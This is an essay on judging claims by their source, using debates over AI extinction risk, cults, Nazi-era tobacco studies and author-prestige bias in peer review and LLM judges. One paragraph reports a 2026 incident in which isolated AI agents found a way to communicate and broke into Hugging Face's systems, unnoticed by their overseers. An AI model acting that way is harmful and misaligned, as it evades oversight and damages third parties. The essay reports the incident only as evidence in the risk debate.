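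A sacrifice is a weaker signal of someone's motives when they gain something in return or give up less than it seems. Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and he gained a large audience, which some people would value more than money. Earlier researchers who resigned over safety presumably did so after receiving their shares, so they gave up less. Employers can also come to expect certain statements. Axios' *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question* (2026) describes an anonymous job applicant who was asked about the company's stock going to zero, admitted that this would not make them happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. An applicant who knows the preferred answer can give it without sacrificing anything.

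On balance, the resignation is good evidence that Coxon means what he says. The scholarship was small compared with the pay at a leading AI company, and one would expect someone who wants to warn the public to seek publicity. His short time at Anthropic matters more, because it limits what he could have seen there. Townhall reports that he stayed less than two months, while he says four. Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he was worried about the future.

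### Sincere people can be wrong

In 1892 Max von Pettenkofer, a 73-year-old German professor of hygiene, drank a broth of cholera bacteria to show that the germ could not cause the disease without the right local conditions. He had only mild symptoms and kept his theory, which was wrong. In 1984 the Australian doctor Barry Marshall drank a culture of *Helicobacter pylori* to support his claim that it causes stomach disease. He developed gastritis, and in 2005 he shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Both men risked their health, so we need the biological evidence to tell which of them was right.

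A probability calculation gives the same result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 percent of researchers at AI companies would come to fear extinction if the risk were serious, and that 25 percent would even if it were not, because they read the same books and talk to the same colleagues. If we picked a researcher at random and knew for certain that they were afraid, the likelihood ratio would be 40/25, or 1.6. That would raise a 10 percent credence that the risk is serious to about 15 percent. A larger sacrifice by the researcher could make us more certain of their fear, but it could not raise the ratio above 1.6.

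The evidence is also weaker because Coxon was not picked at random. Thousands of people work at these companies, so at least one would probably resign in fear whether or not the risk was serious. The public hears much more about that person than about calm colleagues. Readers would learn more from the share of staff who are afraid, and most from the reasons those staff have for their fear.

Coxon's evident sincerity should count for a lot when he reports what his colleagues believe, because he was in a good position to observe it and Hubinger and Marks support him. He could also observe how competition affects the companies, although less well after so short a time at one of them. He could not observe whether AI will kill everyone, because that is a question about the future, and Ball is right that working for an AI company gives little special insight into it. But the subtitle of Ball's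 article also says that working in the industry makes people *less* reliable commentators, and to support that claim one would need to know which way the work distorts their judgement.

Working at an AI company could plausibly distort a person's judgement of the technology's risks either way. People who spend all day on a technology may overestimate its power, while those who own shares in the company have a reason to believe that its work is safe enough to continue. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a new Anthropic employee describes trying to keep enough money to be able to quit or absorb a fall in the shares' value, but recognises that the incentives could still distort their judgement. A commenter asks why the employee would accept shares at all, when the job might involve concluding that a model is unsafe to release. The worry, which *Abel* allows lawyers to raise,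 is that an honest person may slant their judgement without knowing it.

### Critics who profit from AI

The same questions apply to people who dismiss the risk. Jensen Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for advanced AI and has become the world's most valuable company as demand for them has grown. Hong reports that Huang called the predictions of catastrophe irresponsible and put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0 percent. Huang said the warnings made no sense to him, so the people giving them "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", although he did not know what those were.

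This is close to what Lewis called Bulverism. Huang assumes the warnings are wrong, infers a hidden motive from that, and can't say what the motive is. His own interest is much easier to identify, since a slowdown would reduce demand for Nvidia's chips. His assurance should therefore barely shift anyone's beliefs in either direction.

Huang also gave reasons, and these deserve an answer whoever gives them. He said that safety is mainly an engineering problem, that companies should put more engineers on it, and that existing laws hold companies accountable. Readers can test his position better by examining these reasons than by looking at Nvidia's share price. They can ask whether engineers have a method that would work on systems more capable than people, and whether a law that punishes a company after an accident is any use if the accident kills everyone.

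Other critics have different interests. Marc Andreessen invests in AI companies, and LeCun left Meta to start one. Their financial stakes, like Fisher's consultancy, are a reason to check what their arguments leave out. But LeCun had argued against fears of extinction for years before he started his company, so the company can't have been why he first held that view. Ball and Lennard are writers with no obvious stake in the growth of AI, and the superforecasters who gave low probabilities of extinction did not depend on selling chips or models. Nobody can dismiss all the sceptics by pointing to Huang, or everyone who warns of extinction by pointing to Altman.

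Researchers and campaigners who warn of extinction for a living have an interest too, even at charities, because they might lose their jobs if their donors stopped worrying about AI. A reader who can't judge the arguments should therefore pay particular attention when people speak against their own interests. A chipmaker might support a slowdown, for example, or a safety researcher might say the risk is much smaller than they had thought and give up a grant. Even then, the reader should ask what changed the speaker's mind.

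## Judging claims that come from cults and unpleasant people

It is easy to listen to a safety researcher who gives up a grant to say something unwelcome. When a warning comes from members of a sect, employees of a criminal government, or a subculture that most people find strange, a reader has to decide whether to believe it and, separately, whether to spend any time on it.

### Reversed stupidity

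Bad people and foolish people say many true things. Yudkowsky made this point in 2007 in *Reversed Stupidity Is Not Intelligence*, with the example that Stalin believed 2 + 2 = 4. Nobody can find the truth by believing the opposite of what fools say, because fools are not wrong reliably enough. To get 99.99 percent of yes-or-no questions wrong, a person would have to know almost all the answers. Yudkowsky adds that refuting an idea's weakest advocates proves nothing, because even the best idea has some.

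This is the genetic fallacy expressed in terms of probability. Yudkowsky applied this idea to flying saucers in a later essay for the Cato Institute (reprinted in part by Econlib, 2011). Many embarrassing people believe in flying saucers, but this would be evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults. If such cults are equally likely with or without aliens, their existence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

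One reader who commented at Econlib said the cults are a reason to doubt the next reported sighting, because the witness is probably a cultist. Another replied that the cults are no reason to doubt an astronomer who finds signs of life on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti.

*Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information*, a post on LessWrong, turns this into a general objection. People assert some claims, true or not, because the claims flatter a group or test membership in it. In the post's hypothetical example, two respected Mormon archaeologists publish on the same day. One claims that Native Americans descend from ancient Israelites, which Mormons have religious reasons to believe. The other claims that the Zulus descend from Australian Aborigines, which nobody has a motive to believe.

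Suppose a reader starts by giving each claim a 1 percent chance of being true. The Zulu paper might have a ratio of 20, because a respected archaeologist would be very unlikely to make that claim without new evidence. This raises the claim's probability to 17 percent. The paper about the Israelites might have a ratio of only 1.5, which raises its claim to just 1.5 percent. If the reader then learned that a large sect believes in the Zulu connection and that the archaeologist behind the Zulu paper belongs to it, the probability of the Zulu claim should fall most of the way back to 1 percent.

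Discounting a speaker's word can cancel the support it seemed to give a claim, but it can't make the claim less likely than it was before they spoke. One commenter on the post said that a group's failure to find evidence can do this. If a group with every motive to find evidence has searched for many years and found very little, the evidence probably doesn't exist.

### Tobacco research in Nazi Germany

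In 1939 the German scientist Franz Müller compared 86 men with lung cancer to 86 healthy men of the same age, and found more heavy smokers among the patients. Eberhard Schairer and Erich Schöniger published a larger study in 1943. They sent questionnaires to the relatives of 195 people who had died of lung cancer and of 555 who had died of other cancers, and to healthy people. They tried to allow for other causes, such as dust at work, and concluded that lung cancer very probably develops much more often in heavy smokers. *Anti Smoking Initiatives in Nazi Germany* (Dostrovsky, 2008) reports a later analysis which found that chance would produce such a result less than once in ten million times.

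The 1943 study came from an institute in Jena that Adolf Hitler had helped to found with 100,000 Reichsmarks of his own money. Its director, Karl Astel, was a senior SS officer who helped organise the murder of disabled people. *The Campaign Against Tobacco*, a chapter by the historian Robert Proctor, reports that Astel snatched cigarettes from smokers' mouths on the university campus, and that the institute also paid for work by racial hygienists. The institute's supporters made an ad hominem argument too, claiming that only people free of tobacco addiction could do impartial science.

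The Nazi regime campaigned against tobacco partly because it wanted a racially pure and healthy population, as Proctor (1996) explains in *The anti-tobacco campaign of the Nazis*. It would probably have condemned smoking whatever the studies found, so its slogans were almost no evidence that smoking causes cancer. The studies were much better evidence, because they reported a comparison that any hospital could repeat. The physician Fritz Lickint had also already published studies linking smoking to lung cancer in 1929, four years before Hitler took power, according to Times Higher Education's *A case of 'don't inheil'*.

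After the war, hardly anyone used the better of the two studies. Dostrovsky reports that other researchers cited Schairer and Schöniger three times in the 1960s and once in the 1970s, and quotes the biologist James Watson, who said some people thought "that good work simply could not have been done by Nazi scientists." German journals also did not go abroad during the war, and *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a 2020 review, attributes the neglect partly to the war. But poor distribution abroad can't explain why a German bibliography on tobacco and cancer left the study out in 1953.

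Müller's paper was weaker but received slightly more attention. He finished it before the Jena institute existed, cited Jewish authors and did not mention race. British and American researchers referred to it occasionally in the 1950s. This suggests that the other paper received less attention partly because of its connection with Astel, though two papers are too few to be sure. Historians disagree about how much credit Müller deserves. *What was the first epidemiological study of smoking and lung cancer?* (2012) discusses a critique of the view that his study was first, and finds that the studies of the 1950s had far more influence than his.

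A doctor who read the 1943 paper in 1946 had good reason not to take its findings on trust. The sensible response was to interview a few hundred patients in another country. Doll and Hill did this in London, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham did it in the United States. Both pairs published their results in 1950, and readers could accept those results without trusting Astel.

### Scientology and Chelmsford Hospital

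Between 1963 and 1979, the psychiatrist Harry Bailey gave patients at Chelmsford Private Hospital in Sydney what he called deep sleep therapy. Large doses of barbiturates kept them unconscious for days or weeks, and many also received electroconvulsive treatment. Some died. The groups that campaigned against the hospital included the Citizens Commission on Human Rights, which the Church of Scientology helped set up in 1969 and which opposes all psychiatry.

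The authorities did little for years. A royal commission under Justice John Slattery eventually investigated, and reported in 1990 that the treatment had led to 24 deaths.

Scientologists would have accused almost any psychiatric hospital of abusing patients, so their accusation alone was weak evidence of abuse at Chelmsford. But a nurse who worked with the campaign had secretly copied hospital records, which an official could have compared with death certificates without trusting Scientology about anything. Officials could reasonably have ignored the Scientologists' leaflets, but they should have investigated the records.

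Hostility can also make people look where nobody else does. Former patients had complained about Chelmsford, but the Scientologists were among the few outsiders with a motive to spend years on the complaints. But their hostility also limits what their success proves, because a group that searches every psychiatric hospital for scandals will find some even if psychiatry generally helps people. The royal commission's findings did not support the church's wider claims, such as that psychiatrists were to blame for the Holocaust.

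### Why the famous cases mislead

Both cases are well known because the claims turned out to be true, so they show that a terrible source can be right, but not how often. To estimate how often, we would need a list of everything the source asserted. For the Nazi state, that list includes a lot of false racial science, some of it from people the same tobacco institute paid.

Agreement inside a closed group also tells an outsider little. The members may be copying a guru, in which case a hundred of them agreeing is hardly more evidence than one member's opinion. If the group punishes dissent, it is also hard to tell what they believe. Suppose members who believe the doctrine affirm it in public 95 percent of the time, and members who privately doubt it affirm it 85 percent of the time, for fear of losing friends or a home. A believer is then only about 1.1 times as likely as a doubter to affirm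 the doctrine, so hearing a member affirm it is weak evidence that the member believes it and even weaker evidence that it is true.

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why such groups are slow to correct themselves. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side, and one good article may be enough to burst it. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust everyone outside. They may read critics every day, but they have been told in advance that the critics are corrupt or malicious, so each attack confirms what their leaders predicted. Nguyen points out that someone raised in an echo chamber can reason carefully from what they have learned to trust and still be unable to get out.

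This suggests asking how a group explains disagreement. A group that can say which premise an intelligent critic rejects, and why, is healthier than one that can only say what is wrong with the critic. The same test applies to the group's opponents. People who have come to believe that everyone worried about AI belongs to a cult are also ready to treat any argument from that side as a symptom of belonging to one.

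### Attention and belief

People who admire an unreliable thinker often defend them by pointing to one brilliant idea. Whether this is a good defence depends on what they are asking for. Suppose a source makes 100 surprising claims, of which 5 are true. A careful reader checks them all and accepts 90 percent of the true claims and 10 percent of the false ones. On average, that is 4.5 true claims and 9.5 false ones, so only about a third of the accepted claims are true.

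The same reader would do much better with a better source:

| True claims out of 100 | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9.9 | 8% |

The reader is equally skilled in every row. After reading a persuasive argument from the source in the third row, the reader should still think the claim is probably wrong, because the check raises its probability only from 5 to 32 percent. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise it to 81 percent.

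In *Rule Thinkers In, Not Out*, Alexander (2019) argues that a source that is often wrong can still be well worth reading. He imagines a black box that produces scientific hypotheses, half of them false and half as important as relativity. The box would be the most valuable object in the world, and probably still would be if only 1 percent of its hypotheses were true, because scientists could test them and discard the false ones. Alexander thinks many geniuses are like this. Isaac Newton looked for codes in the Bible, and Linus Pauling thought vitamin C cured everything. The ability to see patterns everyone else has missed probably also makes people see patterns that aren't there.

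Alexander therefore recommends choosing thinkers by their best ideas instead of excluding them for their worst. For example, some of his readers lost all respect for Steven Pinker because of Pinker's remarks on AI. Alexander answers that respect is irrelevant, because a writer who supplies arguments you would not have thought of is useful to you even if half of them are wrong.

The black box is so valuable because testing a hypothesis in a laboratory takes far less work than discovering relativity. Readers often face a worse trade-off. Suppose a reader of the source with 5 true claims in 100 spends one day checking each claim and judges 90% of them correctly, whether true or false. Accepting a true claim gains the equivalent of 100 days, and accepting a false one loses 40. On average, the reader gains 4.5 days per claim but spends 1 day checking and loses 3.8 to mistakes, so ignoring the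 source would have been slightly better. If each mistake loses only 10 days, the reader comes out about two and a half days ahead per claim.

Alexander gives some of these warnings himself. He says that if a person has 99 stupid ideas and one that seems good, the good one is more likely to contain a flaw you have missed. He also says that people who don't trust their ability to spot errors should read somebody conventional, as he decided to do on ancient history.

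A commenter on the essay regretted having followed its advice by encouraging people to keep talking to a man in the rationalist community who had good ideas. The man exaggerated when telling people how special they were and, by the commenter's account, admitted that he sometimes lied to them. The commenter thought that listeners who resolve to ignore the bad arguments may still not notice the manipulation, and that a community can detect it better by sharing information about who has been dishonest. The commenter later softened this judgement of the man. Alexander largely agreed with the criticism and said he had been thinking mainly of books, because charisma is harder to resist in person.

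Cults usually recruit in person, so it matters whether someone reads a cult's arguments or attends its meetings. Reading a bad pamphlet wastes an evening, but someone who attends the meetings may gradually lose the outside friends who would have told them the arguments were bad.

*A Valuable Asset in Your Intellectual Portfolio*, another post on LessWrong, distinguishes good guides, whose opinion alone should change your mind, from advisers who have insights you need but whose final verdict should hardly move you. Its example of the second kind is the Chicago School, a group of economists who had important ideas about monopoly but thought certain business practices should basically always be permitted. Anyone who knows this can predict their verdict on the next case, so hearing it adds nothing, but their arguments may still help show which practices are harmful.

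One commenter objected that this turns a difference of degree into a difference of kind, since any expert who beats random guessing should shift your opinion somewhat. The arithmetic is correct, but a verdict you could have predicted should shift it almost not at all. Yudkowsky's forecast of doom is about as predictable as the Chicago School's view of mergers, so a reader learns little from hearing that he has repeated it, even if his reasons are worth studying.

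### The charge that fear of AI is a cult

In September 2026, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, told Fox News that AI companies are in the grip of effective altruism, which he called "a doomsday cult" (Townhall, 2026). He said the group had predicted since the early 2000s, before AI "was a thing", that AI would end humanity, and that the predictions have no basis in technical reality.

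Sankar's dates don't quite fit, because effective altruism took shape around 2010, and the people who predicted doom in the early 2000s were Yudkowsky and a small circle around him. But Sankar is right that the belief is older than the systems people now worry about. Someone who feared AI in 2005 and still fears it today was not persuaded by recent models, so their fear is weak evidence about those models.

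This does not show that the belief is false, and people can compare an early prediction with later events, as the journalist Jesse Singal does in *Will AI Kill You?* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI noticed only when Hugging Face told it. Singal points out that people worried about AI had long argued that a system could do harm without malice, by pursuing a task single-mindedly. The incident is some evidence for that step of their argument, but much weaker evidence that a future system could kill everyone. It also makes Sankar's remark about technical reality hard to defend.

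Some groups around the rationalists deserved the word "cult", or something close to it. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, investigated them for the magazine Asterisk in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) and counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, some harmless and some damaging to their members. The harmful ones tended to cut members off from other people and make them depend on the group for work, housing and friendship. Belief in an approaching catastrophe could make this worse, because people who think they are saving the world will put up with a great deal.

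The most notorious group is the Zizians, named after a blogger known as Ziz. News reports have connected them with six deaths between 2022 and 2025, including that of a United States Border Patrol agent. The members came from the rationalist scene and adopted extreme views about animals and the mind. But they had fallen out with the main rationalist organisations before the killings, and protested against them in 2019.

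These groups are evidence that the community attracts some vulnerable people and gives them dangerous ideas about their own importance. That is a reason to be careful about joining a shared house in Berkeley, and a modest reason to trust the community's judgement less in general, since one that produces several such groups may be bad at noticing bad reasoning. But the Zizians' crimes would be about equally likely whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so they are little or no evidence on that question.

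The wider community does not look much like an echo chamber in Nguyen's sense. Its members argue in public about whether the risk is a few percent or nearly certain, and Garfinkel's attack on Yudkowsky's record appeared on effective altruism's own forum, where it started a long debate among people who take the risk seriously. A group that punished dissent would probably have much less of this. But people who disagree about the size of the risk may still agree too much that it exists, and those who think the whole subject is silly presumably don't stay long.

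Josh Marshall, the founder of the news site Talking Points Memo, is more careful than Sankar. He says he doesn't know enough to settle how dangerous AI is. He finds the popular versions of effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism (the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now) a mixture of absurd and nonsensical ideas, and it gives him "a lot of pause" that so many of the people who warn of extinction belong to these movements. But he insists that the absurdity of their ideas doesn't mean AI is fine.

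The table of 100 claims shows how both parts of this can be right. A reader who discovers that a group holds many absurd beliefs should move it down a row or two, say from 20 true claims in 100 to 5. After the same check, the reader should then give the same argument from that group a credence of 32 percent instead of 69. That is still more than the 5 percent before the check, and evidence from elsewhere still counts in full.

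### Apocalypses that did not happen

People also dismiss the warnings by pointing to earlier ones. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists the technological disasters that were supposed to destroy civilisation, including nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation, and global warming. Civilisation has survived, and the article concludes that the demand for such apocalypses far exceeds the supply.

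Palladium traces the history of the fear that technology will end civilisation. Hardly anyone had this fear during the industrial revolution. In the later nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The first popular fear of this kind came right after the First World War, when writers all over the West suddenly began to predict that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. If people embrace a new prediction of technological apocalypse every generation or so, the popularity of the latest one is poor evidence for it. This is the same objection as in the Mormon archaeologist's case. Palladium accepts that it does not address the arguments themselves, and says that the reasoning behind each prediction should be evaluated separately.

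The record of failures also proves less than it seems to. The interwar fear and the four later ones make five warnings, if we treat them as independent. If such warnings came true half the time, the chance that all five would fail is 3 percent, so the record is strong evidence against the view that they are usually right. But that chance is 59 percent if they came true 10 percent of the time, and 95 percent if they came true 1 percent of the time. The record therefore gives little reason to favor an estimate of 1 percent over the 10 percent that many AI researchers give.

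For two of the five, nuclear war and global warming, it is also too early to say that the danger has passed. A prediction can turn out wrong because people acted on the warning. Fear of another war led to a 1922 treaty limiting warship construction. The treaty did not prevent the Second World War, but governments have at other times reduced a danger after being warned about it.

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left, so every living generation will find that all such predictions have failed so far. Predictions that civilisation would collapse and leave survivors don't have this problem, so their failure is fair evidence that people tend to exaggerate.

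### Who reached the view independently

If belonging to the group makes a person's warning less reliable as evidence, the most useful warnings come from people who would have given them even if they had never belonged. Many of the best-known warnings fail this test. Marshall cites a Wall Street Journal report that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic started the debate of September 2026, spent his formative years among rationalists in London. Evan Hubinger, who publicly supported him, had worked at the institute Yudkowsky founded. Sam Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people in the field interested in highly capable AI. All three may be sincere and well informed, but they don't count as three people who discovered the danger independently.

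People worried that AI might take control before there were any rationalists to get the idea from. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control eventually. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky was not born until 1979. The first edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in 1995, discussed what might happen if the field succeeded. So it is false that only a cult could think of this. But none of these people had seen a system like today's at the time, and their worry is better evidence that the reasoning appeals to able people than that it is right.

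Hinton and Bengio fall in between. Hinton says that until about 2023 he expected AI smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he changed his mind after seeing what language models could do. Bengio also became publicly concerned after the release of ChatGPT. Both had spent their careers outside the rationalist community and risked their reputations by siding with it. But the argument had been circulating for two decades by then, so they probably recognised a conclusion that others had already written down. Their change of mind is still better evidence than another rationalist's agreement, because they had known about neural networks for decades without drawing that conclusion.

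Singal advises lay readers to ignore what he calls the weirdo argument. Rationalists are disproportionately male, perhaps more often autistic than other people, and in some circles given to polyamory and sex parties, but he says readers shouldn't use any of this as a shortcut for discounting what rationalists say about AI. He discloses that he donates to effective altruist causes and knows some of the people involved. In *Three things that I should’ve gotten around to years ago*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson similarly complained about critics who reject the ideas on LessWrong because their advocates are well-off, awkward white male nerds.

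They are right that polyamory has no bearing on whether engineers can control an AI system. Singal is less fair to the computer scientist Cal Newport, whose New York Times column he treats as an example of the weirdo argument. Newport wrote that apocalyptic talk from AI leaders need not mean they have seen evidence the public hasn't, because rationalists always talk about AI this way. This is a sound point about how much such talk reveals, and it doesn't depend on rationalists being strange. Singal thinks Newport went wrong when he presented the Chinese government and Jensen Huang as calmer alternatives. Singal finds it baffling to defer to the Chinese Communist Party on such a question, and says it is silly to treat Huang as unbiased.

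Singal describes himself as "pretty worried" and says he can't be more precise. His advice won't give a lay reader a probability either, but a reader who follows it can ignore the parties and the leather jackets and spend that time on the Hugging Face incident, what Hinton says changed his mind, and the premises that the calmest critics reject.

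## Keeping the author's identity from distorting the judgement

A reader can resolve to ignore an author's parties and leather jackets and still read the argument less generously because of them. An author's name can be evidence, as when an engineer's word supports a calculation that the reader can only partly check. But the name can also make the calculation itself look better or worse, and then the reader counts the name twice without noticing.

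In the bridge example, a partial check with a likelihood ratio of 1.8 and the engineer's word with a ratio of 8 together raised the reader's confidence from 10 to 62 percent. If the engineer's name impresses the reader so much that they give the same check a ratio of 5, their confidence rises to 82 percent, and nothing in the article justifies the extra 20 points.

### How far names sway reviewers

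Scientists have measured this effect in their own peer review, where editors and conference organisers ask a few specialists to review a paper before deciding whether to accept it. In single-blind review the specialists can see who wrote the paper, and in double-blind review they can't.

Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin compared single- and double-blind review at a 2017 computer science conference that accepted 78 of 500 papers (*Reviewer Bias in Single- versus Double-Blind Peer Review*, 2017). Each paper had four reviewers, but only two could see the authors' names and institutions. The researchers used the blind reviewers' scores as a measure of quality and checked whether the other two still favoured certain authors.

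When reviewers could see names, a famous author multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by 1.63 among papers with similar blind scores, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. If a paper would otherwise have a 20 percent chance of a favourable recommendation, a famous author would raise that to 29 percent and a top company to 34 percent. Reviewers could also bid for the papers they wanted to read. Those who saw the names bid for 22 percent fewer papers and preferred those from top universities and companies.

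Some of this may be a response to quality rather than bias. Ivan Stelmakh, Nihar Shah and Aarti Singh pointed out in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) that a couple of blind reviewers measure quality only roughly. If famous authors write better papers on average, the blind scores will miss part of the difference. Reviewers who can see the authors' names may notice it by reading the papers, and will then seem to favour fame.

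Jürgen Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by using a single paper. For *Nobel and Novice* (2022), they invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance paper by Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career research associate. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name.

| Author shown on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
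|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| None | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

The odds of rejection were about six times as high under Inoua's name as under Smith's. The name also affected whether researchers agreed to review the paper. About 39 percent agreed when the invitation named Smith, compared with 31 percent when it named nobody and 29 percent when it named Inoua.

A reviewer might reasonably trust a Nobel laureate more on steps that are hard to check. But the name should have mattered much less than it did, because these reviewers had the whole paper and their job was to find its faults. Either they checked far less than editors assume, or the name changed how they saw the paper. The experiment can't show which, and it used only one paper and one laureate.

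A medical experiment found an effect in the same direction. Kanu Okike and colleagues invented a paper on orthopaedic surgery and listed two prominent surgeons as its authors. They report in *Single-blind vs Double-blind Peer Review in the Setting of Author Prestige* (2016) that 87 percent of reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68 percent of those who didn't.

The best-known study of this kind is harder to interpret. In *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982), Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci resubmitted 12 articles to the psychology journals that had published them, using invented authors and institutions. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the other nine, usually citing serious faults in the method. These journals rejected about 80 percent of all submissions, so random decisions at that rate would produce about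 seven rejections out of nine. The result is at least as much evidence that reviewers are inconsistent as that they are prejudiced against unknown authors, though people often cite it as proof of prejudice.

### What hiding the name achieves

Hiding the author's name from reviewers removes one source of error, but it doesn't make them better at finding mistakes. It also works only if they can't guess who the author is. Claire Le Goues and colleagues asked reviewers at three software conferences to guess, and report in *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (2018) that 74 to 90 percent of reviews contained no correct guess. Reviewers who called themselves experts on a paper's topic guessed more often than others but were no more likely to be right.

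Reviewers can also search for the paper online, and more than a third admitted doing so in a survey by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues (2022) at two other conferences. Some authors are recognisable from a paragraph. Anyone who follows the debate about AI would know an essay by Yudkowsky without the byline, so blinding is least practical for the authors whose names provoke the strongest reactions.

Hiding the name also removes useful information. A reviewer who doesn't know that an author made up data in an earlier study won't know to check the data in this one more closely. Someone who read R. A. Fisher's case for a cancer gene without his name would not have learned about the tobacco money, and would have had less reason to look for the studies he left out. Testimony loses almost all its value without a name. Jacob Coxon's report of private fear at AI companies would be very weak evidence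 if readers couldn't tell whether its author had ever worked at one.

Readers can take the author's identity into account and still prevent most of the distortion by looking at the name last. Multiplying likelihood ratios gives the same answer in any order, so covering the name at first doesn't change the correct result. A reader who does the partial check on the bridge article with the byline covered goes from 10 to 17 percent, and writes that down. The reader then uncovers the name and moves to 62 percent if the author is an engineer, or to 20 percent if the author is a shopkeeper. Having the 17 percent in writing makes it harder to decide afterwards that the check was more convincing than it was.

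Some computer science conferences similarly reveal the authors' names after reviewers have submitted a first opinion. Reviewers can then raise a conflict of interest or a suspicious resemblance to the authors' earlier work, but they have to explain any change to their scores.

### Language models as judges

A reader who doubts their own fairness might ask an AI model to judge the argument instead, but the available tests suggest that they should hide the author's name from the model too.

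In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (2025), Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale had four models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral, rate their agreement with 4,800 texts on 24 social, political and health topics. The researchers collected 192,000 ratings, varying what they told the models about the author. When they gave no information about the author, the models' ratings were very similar. When they attributed the same texts to a person from China, every model's agreement ratings fell. The drop was especially clear for DeepSeek's model. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, so simple national loyalty can't explain the drop.

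An author's nationality is almost no evidence of whether a statement on vaccines is right. Academic prestige is some evidence of quality, and models respond to that as well. For *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?* (2025), Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had a language model produce 27,090 evaluations of economics papers while they varied the authors' names and institutions. The model could tell papers in stronger journals from those in weaker ones, but it also favoured prominent institutions, renowned economists and men.

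In *Prestige over merit* (2025), Anthony Howell and colleagues had models act as reviewers and editors. The models were more likely to reject the same paper if its author came from a less prestigious university, even though their ratings of its quality differed only a little. The affiliation apparently affected their decisions more than it affected their assessment of the content.

These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025, and much more capable ones have replaced them, so the size of the effect may be different today. Readers can measure it by giving a model the text without a name, then with an admired name, then with a despised one, in separate conversations. Any change in the verdict shows how much the name affects that model's judgement. This works less well for a famous essay, because the model may recognise it.

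### The dispute over the order of criticism

Critics who write publicly about an author must decide how much to say about the person and where to say it. A 2023 quarrel on two internet forums led to an unusually explicit argument about this.

A blogger who writes as Omnizoid published a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that called Yudkowsky "frequently, confidently, egregiously wrong". Omnizoid had once greatly admired him and still described him as an interesting thinker, but wanted people to defer to him less. Roughly the first third of the post described this loss of faith and the harm Omnizoid attributed to Yudkowsky's influence. The post then gave three examples as evidence, concerning whether an exact physical copy of a person could lack consciousness, a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had helped to develop, and whether animals are conscious.

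The examples did not fully support the title. One commenter, who had a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, agreed that Yudkowsky was far too confident on all three topics, but pointed out that a few serious philosophers had denied that animals are conscious, that the mistake about physical copies was subtle, and that a leading philosophy journal had published a defence of the decision theory. Showing that someone is *egregiously* wrong requires not only refuting their view but also showing that a competent person would have seen the mistake.

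Yudkowsky replied in a comment. He argued that the post was wrong on two technical points, and refused to go through the rest in detail because the post had opened with personal attacks before supporting them. He accepted that such attacks are sometimes necessary, but said they must come after the points of substance that justify them. He called this a basic rule of "epistemic conduct", meaning conduct in the pursuit of knowledge, and thought that breaking it should have been enough to make people hesitate to upvote the post.

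He had explained the idea at more length in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He wrote there that even someone refuting the theory that the Sun goes round the Earth should first say how we know it doesn't, and only then discuss the biases of the people who believed it. Starting with the biases is what Lewis called Bulverism.

Zack M. Davis, who also writes on LessWrong, replied that this was good advice for writers but not a law of reasoning, because evidence is equally strong wherever it appears on the page. Authors often state a conclusion before the reasons for it, and nobody would object to a post that first said gummed stamps are better than self-adhesive ones and then said that licking things is fun. Davis agreed that remarks about a participant's character are a distraction in a discussion about stamps, but Omnizoid's post was about whether to trust Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had himself begun a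 2007 post about the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould by warning readers about him, though Davis allowed that Yudkowsky might have raised his standards since then.

Another LessWrong member then defended the rule, arguing that many readers don't finish an article and that an accusation can influence them even if they don't consciously believe it. The structure of a text may also influence its writer. The defender argued that a rule should count as one of epistemic conduct if it makes real people's beliefs more accurate, even if a perfect reasoner wouldn't need it. The defender thought the Gould post was a different case, because Gould had died in 2002 and few of the post's readers would have taken offence on his behalf.

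Davis answered that writing for people who won't finish the article gives in to their biases when one should be trying to overcome them. Another participant warned that authors could use the rule to avoid a lot of criticism, by announcing it and then declining to answer anybody who breaks it.

Support for Omnizoid's post in the forum votes fell sharply after Yudkowsky commented. The rule's defender thought Yudkowsky had persuaded people. The other side replied that his comment contained hardly any new arguments, so readers had probably sided with him because he was well known. The votes don't show which explanation is right, but the second would be the same effect that Huber and colleagues found among reviewers.

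### The order of thinking and the order of writing

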